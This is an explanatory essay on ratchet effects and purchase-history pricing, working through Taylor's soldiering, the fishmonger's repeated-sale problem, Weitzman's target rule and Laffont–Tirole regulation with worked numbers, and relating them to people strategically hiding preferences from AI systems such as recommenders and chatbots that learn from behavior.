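# Ratchet effects and purchase-history pricing: what they predict about people hiding preferences from AI systems that learn

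## What do a piece rate and a tracked purchase have in common?

Ratchet effects and purchase-history pricing both involve people who know or suspect that someone is learning from what they do. Workers hold back output because a good month may bring a higher target, and shoppers refuse or conceal purchases because a seller may use the last one to set the next price. Economists have studied the two topics in separate literatures, but the reasoning is nearly the same. It also applies to AI systems that infer what people want from their behavior.

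A machinist on a piece rate earns a fixed sum for each finished part, yet on most days he makes far fewer parts than he could. He has seen the employer respond to a record week by deciding that the job must be easy and cutting the rate, which leaves everyone working faster for the old wage. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who measured factory work, described such men in *Shop Management* (1903). In Taylor's account, employers settle on the most that a given class of worker ought to earn in a day, and the workers soon find out the figure. After two or three cuts, a man decides to work slowly to prevent the next one, and older hands teach younger ones to do the same. Taylor called this "systematic soldiering" and thought that workers did most of it with the deliberate object of "keeping their employers ignorant of how fast work can be ...".

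A century later, in 2000, a shopper ordered a DVD of the film *Titus* from Amazon for $24.49. The next week the price was $26.24. He deleted the electronic tags on his computer that identified him to the store as a regular customer, and the price fell to $22.74. *Amazon Pays a Price for Marketing Test*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported his story along with complaints from other customers, some of whom had concluded that the store was charging its regulars more. Amazon (2000) denied this and said it had varied the discounts at random to see how far lower prices raise sales. If so, deleting the tags only got the man another random discount. Either way, a customer who suspects that a store charges its regulars more has a motive to hide that he is one.

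The worker knows how fast the work can go, and the buyer knows how much the film is worth to him. The employer and the seller would like to know these things, but they have to infer them from ordinary working and buying. They then set the next piece rate or price, and the two sides want opposite things from it.

If any of these conditions fails, the motive to hide weakens or disappears. An employer who already knew each machinist's speed would learn nothing from a slow day, which is why Taylor wanted managers to time the work themselves. A store that could not recognise returning customers would have no purchase history to base a higher price on. And if the employer and the machinist somehow wanted the same piece price, the machinist would have no reason to hide how fast he could work.

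Taylor also worked through an example with two invented workmen, Smart and Honest. Each earns 20 cents an hour and gets a new job that a man could do in one hour. Smart takes four hours and Honest takes an hour and a half. The shop then adopts a premium plan of the time, under which each man's past time becomes his standard and he earns his hourly wage plus a third of the wages he saves by beating that standard. Eventually both do the job in an hour. Smart has saved three hours, or 60 cents in wages, so he gets a 20-cent premium and earns 40 cents for the hour. Honest has saved half an hour, or 10 cents, so he earns a little over 23 cents. Honest showed more of his ability at the start, and he now earns little more than half as much as Smart for the same work.

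### The terms

The *learner* is whoever uses a person's past behavior to update the later terms. It can be an employer, a shop, a regulator, a piece of software, or a teacher who sets longer homework because the class finished last week's early. *Private information* is what the person knows about their own ability, costs or wants that the learner does not. For example, a tenant knows how large a rent increase would make her move out, while her landlord can only guess.

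In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) model private information as a single number, a factory's productivity, which only the factory's managers observe. In most of their analysis, the number takes one of two values. A central planner starts with a probability for each value, revises the probabilities after seeing the factory's first-period output, and then sets the pay scheme for the second period. The managers know this when they choose how much to produce in the first period. Their choice is a case of *strategic revelation*, which means deciding what one's behavior will disclose based on how one expects the learner to respond. The tenant does the same when she lets her landlord see her reading advertisements for other flats.

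The *ratchet effect* occurs when people hold back because good performance now would bring harder terms later. An office cleaner who could finish four floors in a shift might make three last all evening, for fear of being scheduled for four next month. Firms can respond to higher output by raising the output they require or by cutting pay (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*).

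In public finance, "ratchet effect" has an unrelated meaning. It refers to government spending that rises in a war or another crisis and does not fall back when the crisis ends. Both uses take their name from a toothed wheel that turns in one direction, but the public finance one doesn't involve anyone hiding anything from a learner.

*Purchase-history pricing* means setting a customer's price from that customer's past purchases, as when a magazine charges a loyal subscriber more for renewal than it charges a newcomer. Economists call this behavior-based price discrimination. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005) distinguishes a pure form, in which a past purchase matters only for what the seller learns from it, from a related case in which the purchase has also made it a nuisance for the customer to switch suppliers. Only the pure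 form resembles the machinist's situation, where Monday's output matters on Tuesday because of what the employer has inferred from it. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas borrow the term "ratchet effect" for the harm a buyer suffers when a purchase reveals how much the buyer values the good.

The shopper's equivalent of working a slow shift is *demand reduction*, which means refusing a price one would gladly pay in order to get a lower one later. For example, a subscriber reduces demand by cancelling a magazine they like and can afford to renew because they expect a "come back" offer within the month.

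Much depends on *commitment*, the learner's ability to bind itself in advance to how it will use what it learns. A landlord who signs a three-year lease at a fixed rent and then learns that the tenant loves the flat can't raise the rent until the lease runs out. Full commitment is hard because, as Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out, contracts are costly to write and the parties often cannot foresee every situation a contract would have to cover. Somebody therefore keeps some discretion and can use it to act on what the other side has revealed. The other side also has to believe the promise. Taylor noticed that men on a plain daily wage, with no piece price to protect, still worked slowly if they feared that the shop would one day introduce piece rates and use past records to set them. The slow work largely stopped only where they were thoroughly convinced that this would never happen.

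*Pooling* occurs when people with different private information behave alike, so the learner cannot tell them apart. For example, when a teacher asks who has finished, the quick pupils keep their hands down with the slow ones. In a machine shop, fast and slow workers pool by handing in the same count at the end of the day. The pupils could do this without talking to one another, but Taylor saw a good deal of persuasion and social pressure behind it on the shop floor.

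The *horizon* is how long the future relationship matters to the person, and how much. A tourist who will never return has no reason to hide from a café owner how much he enjoyed the coffee, but a daily customer might. Formal models represent the horizon with a number of rounds and a discount factor, which is the weight on each round relative to the one before. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar saved in the next round is worth 90 cents saved today.

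People also differ in whether they consider the future: a *naive* person responds only to present terms, while a *sophisticated* one weighs how present behavior will change future terms. Suppose two customers each value a bag of coffee at $15 and see it offered at $12. The naive customer buys it. The sophisticated customer may walk away if she expects that buying now would raise her price to $14 next week. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025) give several reasons for this difference in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*: some customers know more about data tracking, some are better at planning ahead, and some are less patient. "Naive" therefore describes behavior and implies little about intelligence. Acquisti and Varian (2001) call such customers "myopic" in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* and add that they could just be people who find it unusually burdensome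 to cover their tracks.

### Where the two literatures began

Writing about workers holding back output began with factory work. Taylor was addressing American engineers on piece rates by 1895, and from the 1940s sociologists took factory jobs to observe the practice. *Back to the Shop Floor* (Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019) reviews these studies, including one by Donald Roy, who spent eleven months as a machinist in a steel-processing mill. These sociologists thought much of the restricted output was a reasonable response to the pay scheme, given what the men knew, whereas managers' advisers of the time had attributed it to sentiment.

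The subject's other starting point, and the source of much of its vocabulary, is Soviet planning. Grigoriadis, in lecture slides on the Soviet planning system, traces the idea to work that Joseph Berliner published in 1952. Factory managers understood that planners would use whatever they disclosed about their capacity in later plans. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, describes the usual scheme. A manager received a fixed bonus for reaching a target and a further reward for exceeding it, while superiors based each new target partly on past performance. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, turned this into a mathematical model in which the enterprise knows in advance how targets will be revised. Freixas and colleagues objected that planners in practice seldom commit themselves in this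 way, and they built a model in which the planner is free to respond to the results of the first period. They also expected the argument to apply well beyond central planning, to taxation, delegation inside a firm and long-run relationships generally.

Customer tracking came later, when storing records became cheap. Acquisti and Varian note that a gigabyte of disk storage cost about $11,500 in 1988 and $13 in 2000. Over the same period, websites began to leave cookies, small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. The tags that the DVD buyer deleted were cookies. In Acquisti and Varian's model, the seller can quote different prices to a visitor with no cookie, a visitor whose cookie records a purchase at the earlier price, and a visitor whose cookie records a refusal. Buyers have some simple defences, such as declining the loyalty card, erasing their cookies or paying with a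 different credit card each time.

### AI systems that learn from behavior

Many AI systems are now in the learner's position, and they learn from several kinds of behavior. A recommendation system, the software that selects the next video or product for a person, infers tastes largely from choices such as clicks. Chatbot companies also collect ratings. In explaining what went wrong with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to raise. The company also compares candidate models by which of two answers people prefer and by patterns of use.

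Conversation is another source of information. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of language models that adapt to a person over time, gave a model a summary of the person's past conversations and told it to tailor its answers accordingly, but not to state directly that it had the summary.

All of this is mostly the same as the machinist's situation. The person has private information, ordinary behavior discloses it, and a learner uses it to decide what the person gets next. Whether the two sides' interests conflict varies from system to system. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models a platform whose only goal is engagement and which earns one unit from every click. A naive user considers only the current recommendation, while a strategic user clicks in whatever pattern brings the best recommendations in the long run. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024)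 draws the implication that anyone inferring preferences from clicks has to consider what people believe about the algorithm and whether they are looking ahead, as well as what they like.

Computer scientists model the case without conflict as an *assistance game*. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a game in which a person who knows their own preference acts, an AI assistant that sees the action but not the preference responds, and both then receive the same reward. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), assistance games differ from other games in which one side holds the information and the other responds because the assistant aims to maximise the person's utility.

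A person in an assistance game can still act strategically, but does so to inform the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use the example of a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks, where only the person knows which. If one placement fits both shapes and another fits only the shape the person wants, the person has reason to choose the second, because it shows the robot which shape that is.

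Someone shopping for a sofa through a chatbot could be in either position. Suppose he would pay up to $900. An assistant that shares his aims can use that figure to skip sofas above that price, so he benefits from stating it at once. If the chatbot works for the furniture store, the store can use the same figure to work out how much it can charge him.

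## Why does it pay to hide what you want or can do?

The sofa buyer gains by keeping quiet about his $900 only if the store would have used the figure against him. How the store responds to his silence depends on which other buyers it expects to stay silent. Economists usually simplify this circular problem to two rounds so that it can be checked by hand.

### Selling the same thing twice

A seller offers a buyer one fish on Monday and another on Tuesday. The fish cost the seller nothing. The buyer values a fish the same on both days, and the seller knows only that this value is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each day the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. Both care about Tuesday as much as Monday. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014) call this the fishmonger's problem in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*.

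It helps to picture seventy buyers instead of one, with values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and a seller who can recognise each of them on Tuesday.

Suppose first that the seller ignores what happened on Monday and asks one price, p, on both days. A share 1 − p of the buyers will pay it, so each day brings in p(1 − p) per buyer, which is largest at p = 0.5. At that price, 35 people buy each day, and the seller collects 35 over the two days, or 0.5 for each of the 70 buyers.

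Now let the seller use the history, and let the buyers be naive, so that each of them buys whenever the price is below their value. Call Monday's price a. On Tuesday the seller knows that everyone who bought has a value of at least a, and that everyone who refused has a value below it. The refusers are a small market of their own, with values from 0 to a. The best price for them is a/2, which half of them will pay. For Monday's buyers the best price is a again, provided a is at least 0.5, because a higher price would lose more in sales than it gained. Over the two days the seller earns, per buyer,

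a(1 − a) + a(1 − a) + (a/2)(a/2) = 2a − 7a²/4.

The seller's total revenue over the two days is largest at a = 4/7. Thirty of the seventy buyers pay 4/7 on both days, and twenty of the forty refusers pay 2/7 on Tuesday. The total is 40, or 4/7 per buyer, which matches the figure Patel and colleagues give for an all-naive population. Monday's revenue is only slightly lower than under the fixed price (0.245 per buyer against 0.25), and the seller makes twenty extra sales on Tuesday to people who would not have paid 4/7.

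Suppose a buyer values a fish at 0.8. If she buys one on both Monday and Tuesday at 4/7, she gains 0.229 each time, or 0.457 in total. If she refuses on Monday, the seller mistakes her for someone who values a fish at less than 4/7 and offers her Tuesday's fish at 2/7. She then gains 0.8 − 0.286 = 0.514. In this simplest form of demand reduction, she gets one fish instead of two but still comes out ahead, because the lower price on Tuesday saves her more than she gave up by not buying on Monday.

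A buyer with value v does better to refuse on Monday than to buy twice whenever v − 2/7 is more than 2(v − 4/7), which is true for every v below 6/7. So twenty of the thirty people who were meant to buy on Monday would do better to refuse. If they all did, and the seller kept the same prices, revenue would drop from 40 to about 23.

### What happens when the seller expects it

A seller who knew this would change the prices, and buyers would respond. Devanur and colleagues first try the obvious prices of 0.5 on Monday and 0.25 on Tuesday for anyone who didn't buy on Monday. A buyer with a value just above 0.5 gains almost nothing by buying on both days and about 0.25 by waiting until Tuesday. Only buyers with values of 0.75 or more would buy on Monday.

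If everyone below 0.75 waits, the refusers have higher values on average than the seller assumed, and the best price for them is 0.375. Anyone who buys on Monday has shown a value of at least 0.75, so the seller will charge them 0.75 on Tuesday. At these prices, only people with values above 0.875 still want to buy on Monday. Another round of the same reasoning moves the cutoff to 0.9375, and further rounds move it towards 1, so a Monday price of 0.5 ends up selling nothing.

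To resolve this, we look for an equilibrium, a set of prices and choices at which nobody gains by choosing differently and the seller's beliefs about buyers are correct. Let p be Monday's price, and let t be the value at which a buyer is indifferent between buying and refusing. Everyone with a value above t buys. On Tuesday the seller sets a price of t/2 for those who refused, by the same logic as before, and a price of t for those who bought (or 0.5 if t is below 0.5).

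Someone who values the fish at exactly t must be indifferent between buying and refusing on Monday. Buying gives them t − p on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, when the price will be at least t. Refusing gives them t − t/2, because they can buy on Tuesday at t/2. These are equal when t = 2p, so only people who value the fish at twice Monday's price or more will buy it on Monday. The price after a refusal, t/2, is then p.

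The seller now earns, per person, p(1 − 2p) on Monday, 2p(1 − 2p) on Tuesday from those who bought on Monday, and p² on Tuesday from those who refused. The total, 3p − 5p², is largest at p = 0.3. Of the seventy people, the 28 with values above 0.6 pay 0.3 on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday. The 21 with values between 0.3 and 0.6 refuse on Monday and pay 0.3 on Tuesday. The other 21 never buy. The seller collects 31.5, or 0.45 per person.

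| | Monday's price | Tuesday, after a purchase | Tuesday, after a refusal | Seller earns, per buyer | Average gain to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed price | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| History used, naive buyers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| History used, sophisticated buyers | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Using the purchase history helps the seller against naive buyers and hurts the seller against sophisticated ones. A mix of the two can leave the seller with even less than 0.45. Buyers who think ahead do better than they would under the fixed price, but there is some waste, because 21 people go without a Monday fish that cost nothing to supply and was worth 0.45 to them on average.

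### Why the indifferent buyers refuse

It is unclear why the 21 people in the middle would refuse on Monday. Someone with a value of 0.45 who buys on Monday gains 0.15, then faces a price of 0.6 on Tuesday and doesn't buy again. If he refuses on Monday, he buys on Tuesday at 0.3 and also gains 0.15.

Suppose some of these people bought on Monday instead, so that everyone with a value above 0.5 bought. The refusers would all have values below 0.5, so the seller would offer them a lower price on Tuesday, 0.25, and would charge Monday's buyers 0.5. Someone with a value just above 0.5 would gain about 0.2 by buying on Monday and about 0.25 by waiting, so everyone with a value below 0.55 would refuse. The same reasoning would move the cutoff to 0.575, and so on up towards 0.6. Now suppose that everyone with a value up to 0.7 refused. The price after a refusal would be 0.35, and those near the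 top of the group would do better to buy on Monday at 0.3. The only stable cutoff is therefore 0.6. If fewer people refused, Tuesday's low price would be lower.

The exact tie also comes from counting the two days equally. If a gain on Tuesday is worth only 0.9 of a gain on Monday, and Monday's price is still 0.3, the cutoff falls to about 0.545 and the price after a refusal to about 0.273. A buyer with a value of 0.4 gains 0.1 by buying on Monday and about 0.11 by waiting, so he is better off waiting, as is everyone else whose value lies between Monday's price and the cutoff. A little impatience therefore removes the tie, though it also shrinks the group that hides.

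The 28 people with values above 0.6 gain more by buying on Monday. A buyer with a value of 0.8 gains 0.5 on Monday and 0.2 on Tuesday, but only 0.5 in total if she refuses on Monday. She reveals that she is a keen customer because the seller in effect pays her to, by charging 0.3 on Monday instead of the 0.5 that a seller who kept no records would charge.

### Why no cleverer scheme rescues the seller

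If every buyer is sophisticated, no other way of setting prices from purchase history would raise the 0.45 above what the fixed price earns. Devanur and colleagues give a short proof, which generalises a 1984 result by the economists David Baron and David Besanko.

Tracked prices cannot earn the seller more than 0.5 per buyer over the two days if buyers choose what is best for them over both days. Suppose a scheme did earn more. A seller with a single fish could then ask the buyer for his value, toss a coin to pick Monday or Tuesday, and give him the deal the scheme would have given such a buyer on that day. Whatever value he reported, his expected gain would be half of what it was under the two-day scheme, so he would have no more reason to mislead her than before. She would average more than 0.25 on one fish, but 0.25 is the most that any method of selling can earn from one such buyer in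 one sale. The proof does not cover naive buyers because they do not choose what is best for them over the two days. That is how the seller can earn 0.571 from them.

Lemarié and Vergari (2021), in *Monopoly strategy with purchase-dependent preferences and endogenous preference change*, describe Fudenberg and Villas-Boas's survey as concluding that a single seller facing rational buyers with stable tastes never profits from basing prices on purchase history and would rather charge the same price throughout.

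In their own model, buyers have a motive to hide their tastes only if what they want today is a good guide to what they will want tomorrow. The model includes goods for which one purchase reduces the need for the next. A farmer who sprays a field has fewer pests left and values a second spraying less. If the need drops far enough, a purchase on Monday is a sign of a low value on Tuesday, and the seller offers past buyers a lower price than new ones. Buying early then earns a discount, so the keenest customers have a reason to make themselves known.

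Hiding a high value can pay even when a buyer's value today is an imperfect guide to their value tomorrow. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) models buyers whose value changes from one period to the next but whose chance of having a high value stays the same. Suppose the value is either 1 or 0.5 in each period. Each buyer knows their own chance of having the high value, while the seller knows only that it could be anything from 0 to 1. If the seller asks 0.6 in the first period, a buyer whose value is 1 in that period gains 0.4 by accepting. But the seller will infer that the buyer is likely to have the high value again and ask 1 next time, which leaves the buyer no gain. If the buyer refuses, the next price is 0.5, and the buyer gains 0.5 if their value is 1 again.

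A buyer with a nine-in-ten chance of a high value expects 0.45 from refusing, and refuses, while a buyer with a three-in-ten chance expects only 0.15, and accepts. People who will want the product nearly every time therefore turn it down, and it sells to people who will want it only occasionally. Loginova and Taylor call this "reverse screening". It makes purchases harder for the seller to interpret, because accepting a high price no longer identifies the best customers.

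In the model, buyers also have a reason to refuse that works in the opposite direction. A buyer whose value today is only 0.5 may refuse a price slightly below that, giving up a small gain, to convince the seller that the value really is low, since a keener buyer would have accepted. In some equilibria the seller prevents this by setting the first price below the lowest value any buyer could have. More often than not, the seller does best with a first price that reveals nothing useful.

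### A target that follows output

The same trade of present gain against future terms appears in a bonus scheme, where the arithmetic is simpler. Weitzman studied an enterprise that weighs the reward for good performance now against the tougher targets it will bring. In the simplest rule of this kind, a worker earns a bonus b for each unit above a target and loses the same amount for each unit below it. The next target moves a fraction L of the way from the old target to what the worker actually produced:

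next target = target + L × (output − target).

Say the bonus is $1 a unit, L is 0.4, and a salesperson has been selling 100 units a year against a target of 100. One year she sells 110 and earns a $10 bonus. Her target for the next year is 104. She goes back to selling 100 and loses $4. The target falls to 102.4, then 101.44, and she loses $2.40, then $1.44, and so on. These losses add up to exactly $10.

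She has paid back the whole bonus. The $10 was in effect a loan from her employer, and all she gained from her good year was the use of the money until she had to repay it.

What the loan is worth depends on the interest rate, r. One extra unit today brings in b now. It raises the target by L next year, by L(1 − L) the year after, by L(1 − L)² the year after that, and so on. In today's money, the lost bonuses come to

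b × [L/(1 + r) + L(1 − L)/(1 + r)² + …] = b × L/(r + L).

Subtracting this from b leaves the bonus the worker really faces:

b × r/(r + L).

With r = 0.1 and L = 0.4, the salesperson keeps 0.1/0.5, or one fifth, of the stated bonus. Her repayments are worth $8 today, which leaves her $2 of her $10. The fraction is the same for a lasting improvement. If she sold 110 every year from now on, her bonuses would be $10, $6, $3.60 and so on, worth $22 today. If the target never moved, she would collect $10 every year, worth $110 today.

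A worker who sees this will work as hard as they would for a 20-cent bonus. An employer who wants the effort a $1 bonus would otherwise produce has to advertise $5.

| Share of the gap the target closes each year | Worker keeps of each dollar, at 10% interest | Worker keeps of each dollar, at 50% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 cents | 83 cents |
| 0.4 | 20 cents | 56 cents |
| 1 (next target equals last output) | 9 cents | 33 cents |

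The interest rate here represents how much the worker discounts future pay. A person who is short of money, or who doubts that the job will last, discounts it heavily and so has less reason to hold back. A salesperson in the last year before retirement keeps the full dollar, because no later target matters. With one year left after this one, the salesperson would keep 64 cents.

An employer who reviews targets more often to keep them accurate also weakens the bonus, at least for workers who plan to stay. Interest of 10% a year is only about 0.8% a month, so if the target closed 40% of the gap every month, a patient worker would keep about two cents of each dollar.

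*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) describes a similar rule that the central sales division of CCU, Chile's largest drinks company, adopted in 2014. Each salesperson's monthly goal for a type of product is 25% of last month's sales, plus 15% of the month before, 10% of the month before that, and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. A hundred extra cases in March therefore add 25 to April's goal, 15 to May's, 10 to June's and 50 to next March's, a total of 100 within a year. If commission were proportional to sales minus the goal, a salesperson would keep about five cents of each extra dollar earned, once the later losses are discounted at 10% a year and subtracted. CCU's commission actually depends on the ratio of sales to goal, and only between roughly 75% and 125%, so the amount kept varies with how the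 month is going.

### A fixed rule and a learner that draws conclusions

The salesperson and the fish buyer both give something up now to get better terms later, but only the buyer is hiding information. A formula raises the salesperson's target by the same amount whether or not her employer knows how much she can sell, so she would hold back either way. If the fishmonger already knew that the buyer's value was 0.8, he would charge her about 0.8 on Tuesday whatever she did on Monday, and refusing would gain her nothing.

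Other people's behavior also affects the fish buyer but not the salesperson. The salesperson keeps the same 20 cents whether or not her colleagues hold back. The fish buyer gains a lot by refusing when most refusers really do have low values, as in the naive crowd, and much less when the seller knows that half of them are pretending.

Freixas and colleagues replace Weitzman's fixed rule with a planner who, like the fishmonger, draws conclusions by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Laffont and Tirole group Weitzman's paper with work on ratchet effects that uses "nonoptimal mechanisms", meaning that it takes the pay rule as given instead of working out the best one available.

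A numerical example using their equations shows what happens to a factory when the planner draws conclusions about it. The factory is equally likely to be weak or strong. Making y units costs a weak factory y²/2 and a strong one y²/4. Each unit is worth 2 to the planner, who pays a bonus per unit plus a lump sum, which may be a charge to the factory. Every rouble paid to the factory costs the state two to raise. The planner wants even a weak factory to stay open, so it sets a lump sum that just lets a weak factory break even.

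If there were only one period, the planner's best bonus would be about 0.86 a unit. The strong factory would make 1.71 units, twice as many as a weak one, and earn a profit of 0.37. It would earn this only because the planner could not tell which kind it was. A planner who was sure the factory was strong would set the lump sum to take all its profit. A planner who was sure it was weak would raise the bonus to 1, and the strong factory would earn 0.50.

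With a second period added and the first bonus still at 0.86, a strong factory that produces what suits it earns 0.37 now and nothing later, because its output reveals that it is strong. If it makes only as much as a weak factory would, it earns 0.18 now. The planner then learns nothing and offers the same terms again, so the factory earns 0.37 in the second period. Hiding means giving up 0.18 now to gain 0.37 later, so the strong factory pools with the weak one.

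The planner can get a strong factory to reveal itself by setting a larger first bonus, because the more each unit pays, the more the factory loses by making too few. If strong factories normally revealed themselves, one that did not would pass for weak and earn 0.50 in the second period. To outweigh that, the first bonus has to reach about 1.41, well over 1.5 times the best one-period bonus. More generally, Freixas and colleagues find that one should expect a higher bonus in the first period than a planner with only one period would choose. Similarly, the fishmonger gives up some of Monday's takings by setting a price of 0.3, which gets the 28 keenest buyers to reveal themselves.

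## What happens when the relationship lasts and the learner cannot bind itself?

A planner can pay strong factories to reveal themselves, but the payment has to be large because the planner will take all their profit afterwards. The planner would gain by promising to leave them some of that profit. If managers don't believe the promise, this year's planner has to compensate them for the harm they expect from next year's. A learner whose promises aren't believed likewise has to make up for what people expect it to do later.

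### Paying an efficient firm to reveal itself

In the earlier example, where factories are equally likely to be weak or strong, every strong factory hides when the first bonus is at most about 1.21 a unit, and none does from 1.41 upwards. Between those values, Freixas and colleagues find that some hide and some don't. At a bonus of 1.25, a strong factory gives up 0.39 by passing for weak. The later gain from hiding is 0.37 if all strong factories hide, which doesn't cover that loss, and 0.50 if the others all reveal themselves, which more than covers it. Hiding and revealing are equally profitable when about 45% of strong factories reveal themselves.

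The table compares the planner's options. Welfare here is the value of the output minus the cost of making it and the waste from raising the money to pay for it.

| First-period bonus | Strong factories that reveal themselves | Welfare over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 (the best bonus if all of them hide) | None | 2.43 |
| 1.25 | 45% | 2.46 |
| 1.41 | All | 2.24 |
| 0.86 in both periods, with a promise that everyone believes | All | 2.57 |

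Getting every strong factory to reveal itself is worse for the planner than learning nothing. A planner that cannot commit does best with a bonus of about 1.25, which leaves more than half of the strong factories hidden. If the planner can commit, strong factories have no reason to hide, because the terms will stay the same whatever they produce.

The planner could instead offer first-period terms so harsh that a weak factory would rather close. A strong factory could then hide its strength only by closing too and losing a whole period's profit. In this example, such terms yield 2.25. Freixas and colleagues show that they are sometimes the planner's best choice, even when a planner with only one period would keep both kinds of factory open.

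### Taking the money and leaving

In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) study a regulator who pays a firm to carry out the same project twice. The regulator sees what the project cost, but not how efficient the firm is or how hard its managers worked to keep the cost down.

Suppose that, without special effort, the project would cost an efficient firm $10 million and an inefficient one $10.5 million. Cutting the cost by e million dollars takes effort that the managers would need $e²/2 million to make up for. The best cut is $1 million, because beyond that each extra dollar saved takes more than a dollar's worth of effort. A regulator that knew which firm it faced would therefore set a cost of $9 million or $9.5 million, reimburse it, and add a fee of $0.5 million, which would just make up for the effort and leave neither firm a profit.

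A regulator who doesn't know whether the firm is efficient might offer both deals and let the firm choose. If an efficient firm takes the $9.5 million deal, its managers need to cut only $0.5 million, which takes effort worth $0.125 million, so they keep $0.375 million of the fee. The next year the regulator, believing the firm is inefficient, offers the same deal and they keep another $0.375 million. To get the firm to choose the $9 million deal and reveal that it is efficient, the regulator has to leave it a profit of $0.75 million in the first year, which takes a fee of $1.25 million.

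But an inefficient firm can take that fee too. Its managers would have to cut costs by $1.5 million, which takes effort worth $1.125 million, and would come out $0.125 million ahead. The following year the regulator would again expect a cost of $9 million, but for a fee of only $0.5 million. The firm would lose money on those terms, so it would quit after the first year. The Nobel Prize (2014) committee notes in its account of Tirole's work that such a firm may "take the money and run".

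The regulator can prevent this by setting the two deals further apart. With these numbers, the two costs have to differ by at least $0.75 million instead of $0.5 million. For example, the regulator could let the inefficient firm spend $9.75 million and accept that its managers will work less than they should.

### Why some pooling survives

The problem is much harder with more than two kinds of firm, because a firm can then pretend to be only slightly less efficient. This costs it almost nothing now and earns it noticeably more later. Suppose the first year's terms let an efficient firm keep every dollar it saves. Its managers do best that year by bringing the cost down to $9 million. If they let it drift up to $9.1 million, they lose $100,000 in payments but save effort worth $95,000, so pretending costs them only $5,000. The next year, the regulator mistakes theirs for a firm whose costs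 start at $10.1 million and overpays them by $95,000.

To stop this, the regulator has to set the costs of neighboring kinds of firm almost $1 million apart, however similar the firms are. With ten kinds of firm spaced $0.1 million apart, the true difference between the best and the worst is $0.9 million, but the costs the regulator sets would have to span more than $8.5 million. Laffont and Tirole prove that if a firm's efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-year scheme can get every firm to reveal its efficiency.

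They also find that when firms differ little, the regulator does best with a lot of pooling. The simplest way to get it is to set the same cost target for every firm. The least efficient firms may then work harder in the first year than they would under a regulator who knew everything, because the regulator sets a tough target to keep the efficient firms from slacking.

If the firm's efficiency varies a little from year to year, full revelation becomes possible, but the regulator still does better by setting a single target for everyone.

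### A promise not to use the answer

If the regulator can commit, its best policy is to offer the best one-year terms twice, ignoring what the first year reveals. Laffont and Tirole (1985) gave the reason in an earlier version of the paper. A scheme that treats the two years differently gives a firm the same incentives as a lottery between two one-year schemes. Because each extra unit of effort is more unpleasant than the last, the regulator does at least as well by replacing the lottery with its average.

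Such a promise is hard to keep because one administration can't bind the next and regulators review prices periodically. Freixas and colleagues add that a planner may also learn from other sources, so a full commitment would have to state in advance how the terms will change with every piece of news.

A long-term contract that the regulator can't break is not enough either, because both sides may later want to change it. The best one-year terms require less than full effort from inefficient firms, so that efficient firms gain less by imitating them. Once a firm has shown itself to be inefficient in the first year, it and the regulator could both gain by switching to full effort. Efficient firms foresee the switch, so they have more reason to pose as inefficient. To prevent this, the regulator would need to commit never to renegotiate, even when the firm asks.

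A regulator that cannot bind itself can still limit how much it learns. The Nobel committee mentions regulators who try to commit to reviewing a price cap infrequently. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) recommends weaker incentives and gradual learning for an authority that can't write long-term contracts. The authority learns faster about complex, unprofitable businesses than about simple, profitable ones.

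### A buyer who never gives anything away

The same difficulty becomes extreme when a seller meets the same buyer many times. Suppose a buyer values a fish at either $1 or $3, and the seller will offer one every day for ten days. On the first day the seller asks $2. A buyer who values the fish at $3 gains $1 by accepting, but the seller then knows the buyer's value and asks $3 on each of the nine remaining days. If the buyer refuses and the seller concludes that the buyer's value is $1, the seller asks $1 on those nine days, and the buyer gains $2 a day, or $18 in all.

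To make accepting worthwhile, the seller would have to give away the first fish plus $15 in cash. A buyer who values a fish at $1 would take that offer too and then refuse to pay $3, just as the inefficient firm takes its fee and leaves. So no price above $1 separates the two buyers early on, and the seller learns nothing when both refuse. The seller does better by asking $1 and making a sale. The seller can try a higher price only near the end, when the buyer has few days of low prices left to protect.

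Devanur and colleagues credit the general result to Hart and Tirole (1988), who proved it for two possible values, and to Schmidt (1993), who extended it to any set of discrete values. In every equilibrium, the price stays at the lowest value any buyer might have, except in the last few rounds, and the number of those rounds doesn't grow as the relationship gets longer. When values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the lowest is zero, and the seller's total revenue stops growing with the number of rounds. By contrast, a fixed price of 0.5 would earn 25 over 100 rounds and 250 over 1,000.

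The two-day solution has a cutoff between buyers who accept and buyers who refuse, but Devanur and colleagues show that this fails with just three days. A buyer exactly at the cutoff who accepts gains something on the first day and nothing afterwards, because the seller will never again ask less than the cutoff. A buyer who refuses can buy on both remaining days, paying no more than the first price on the second day and less than the cutoff on the third. Refusing is always worth more, wherever the cutoff lies, so a three-day solution cannot have such a cutoff.

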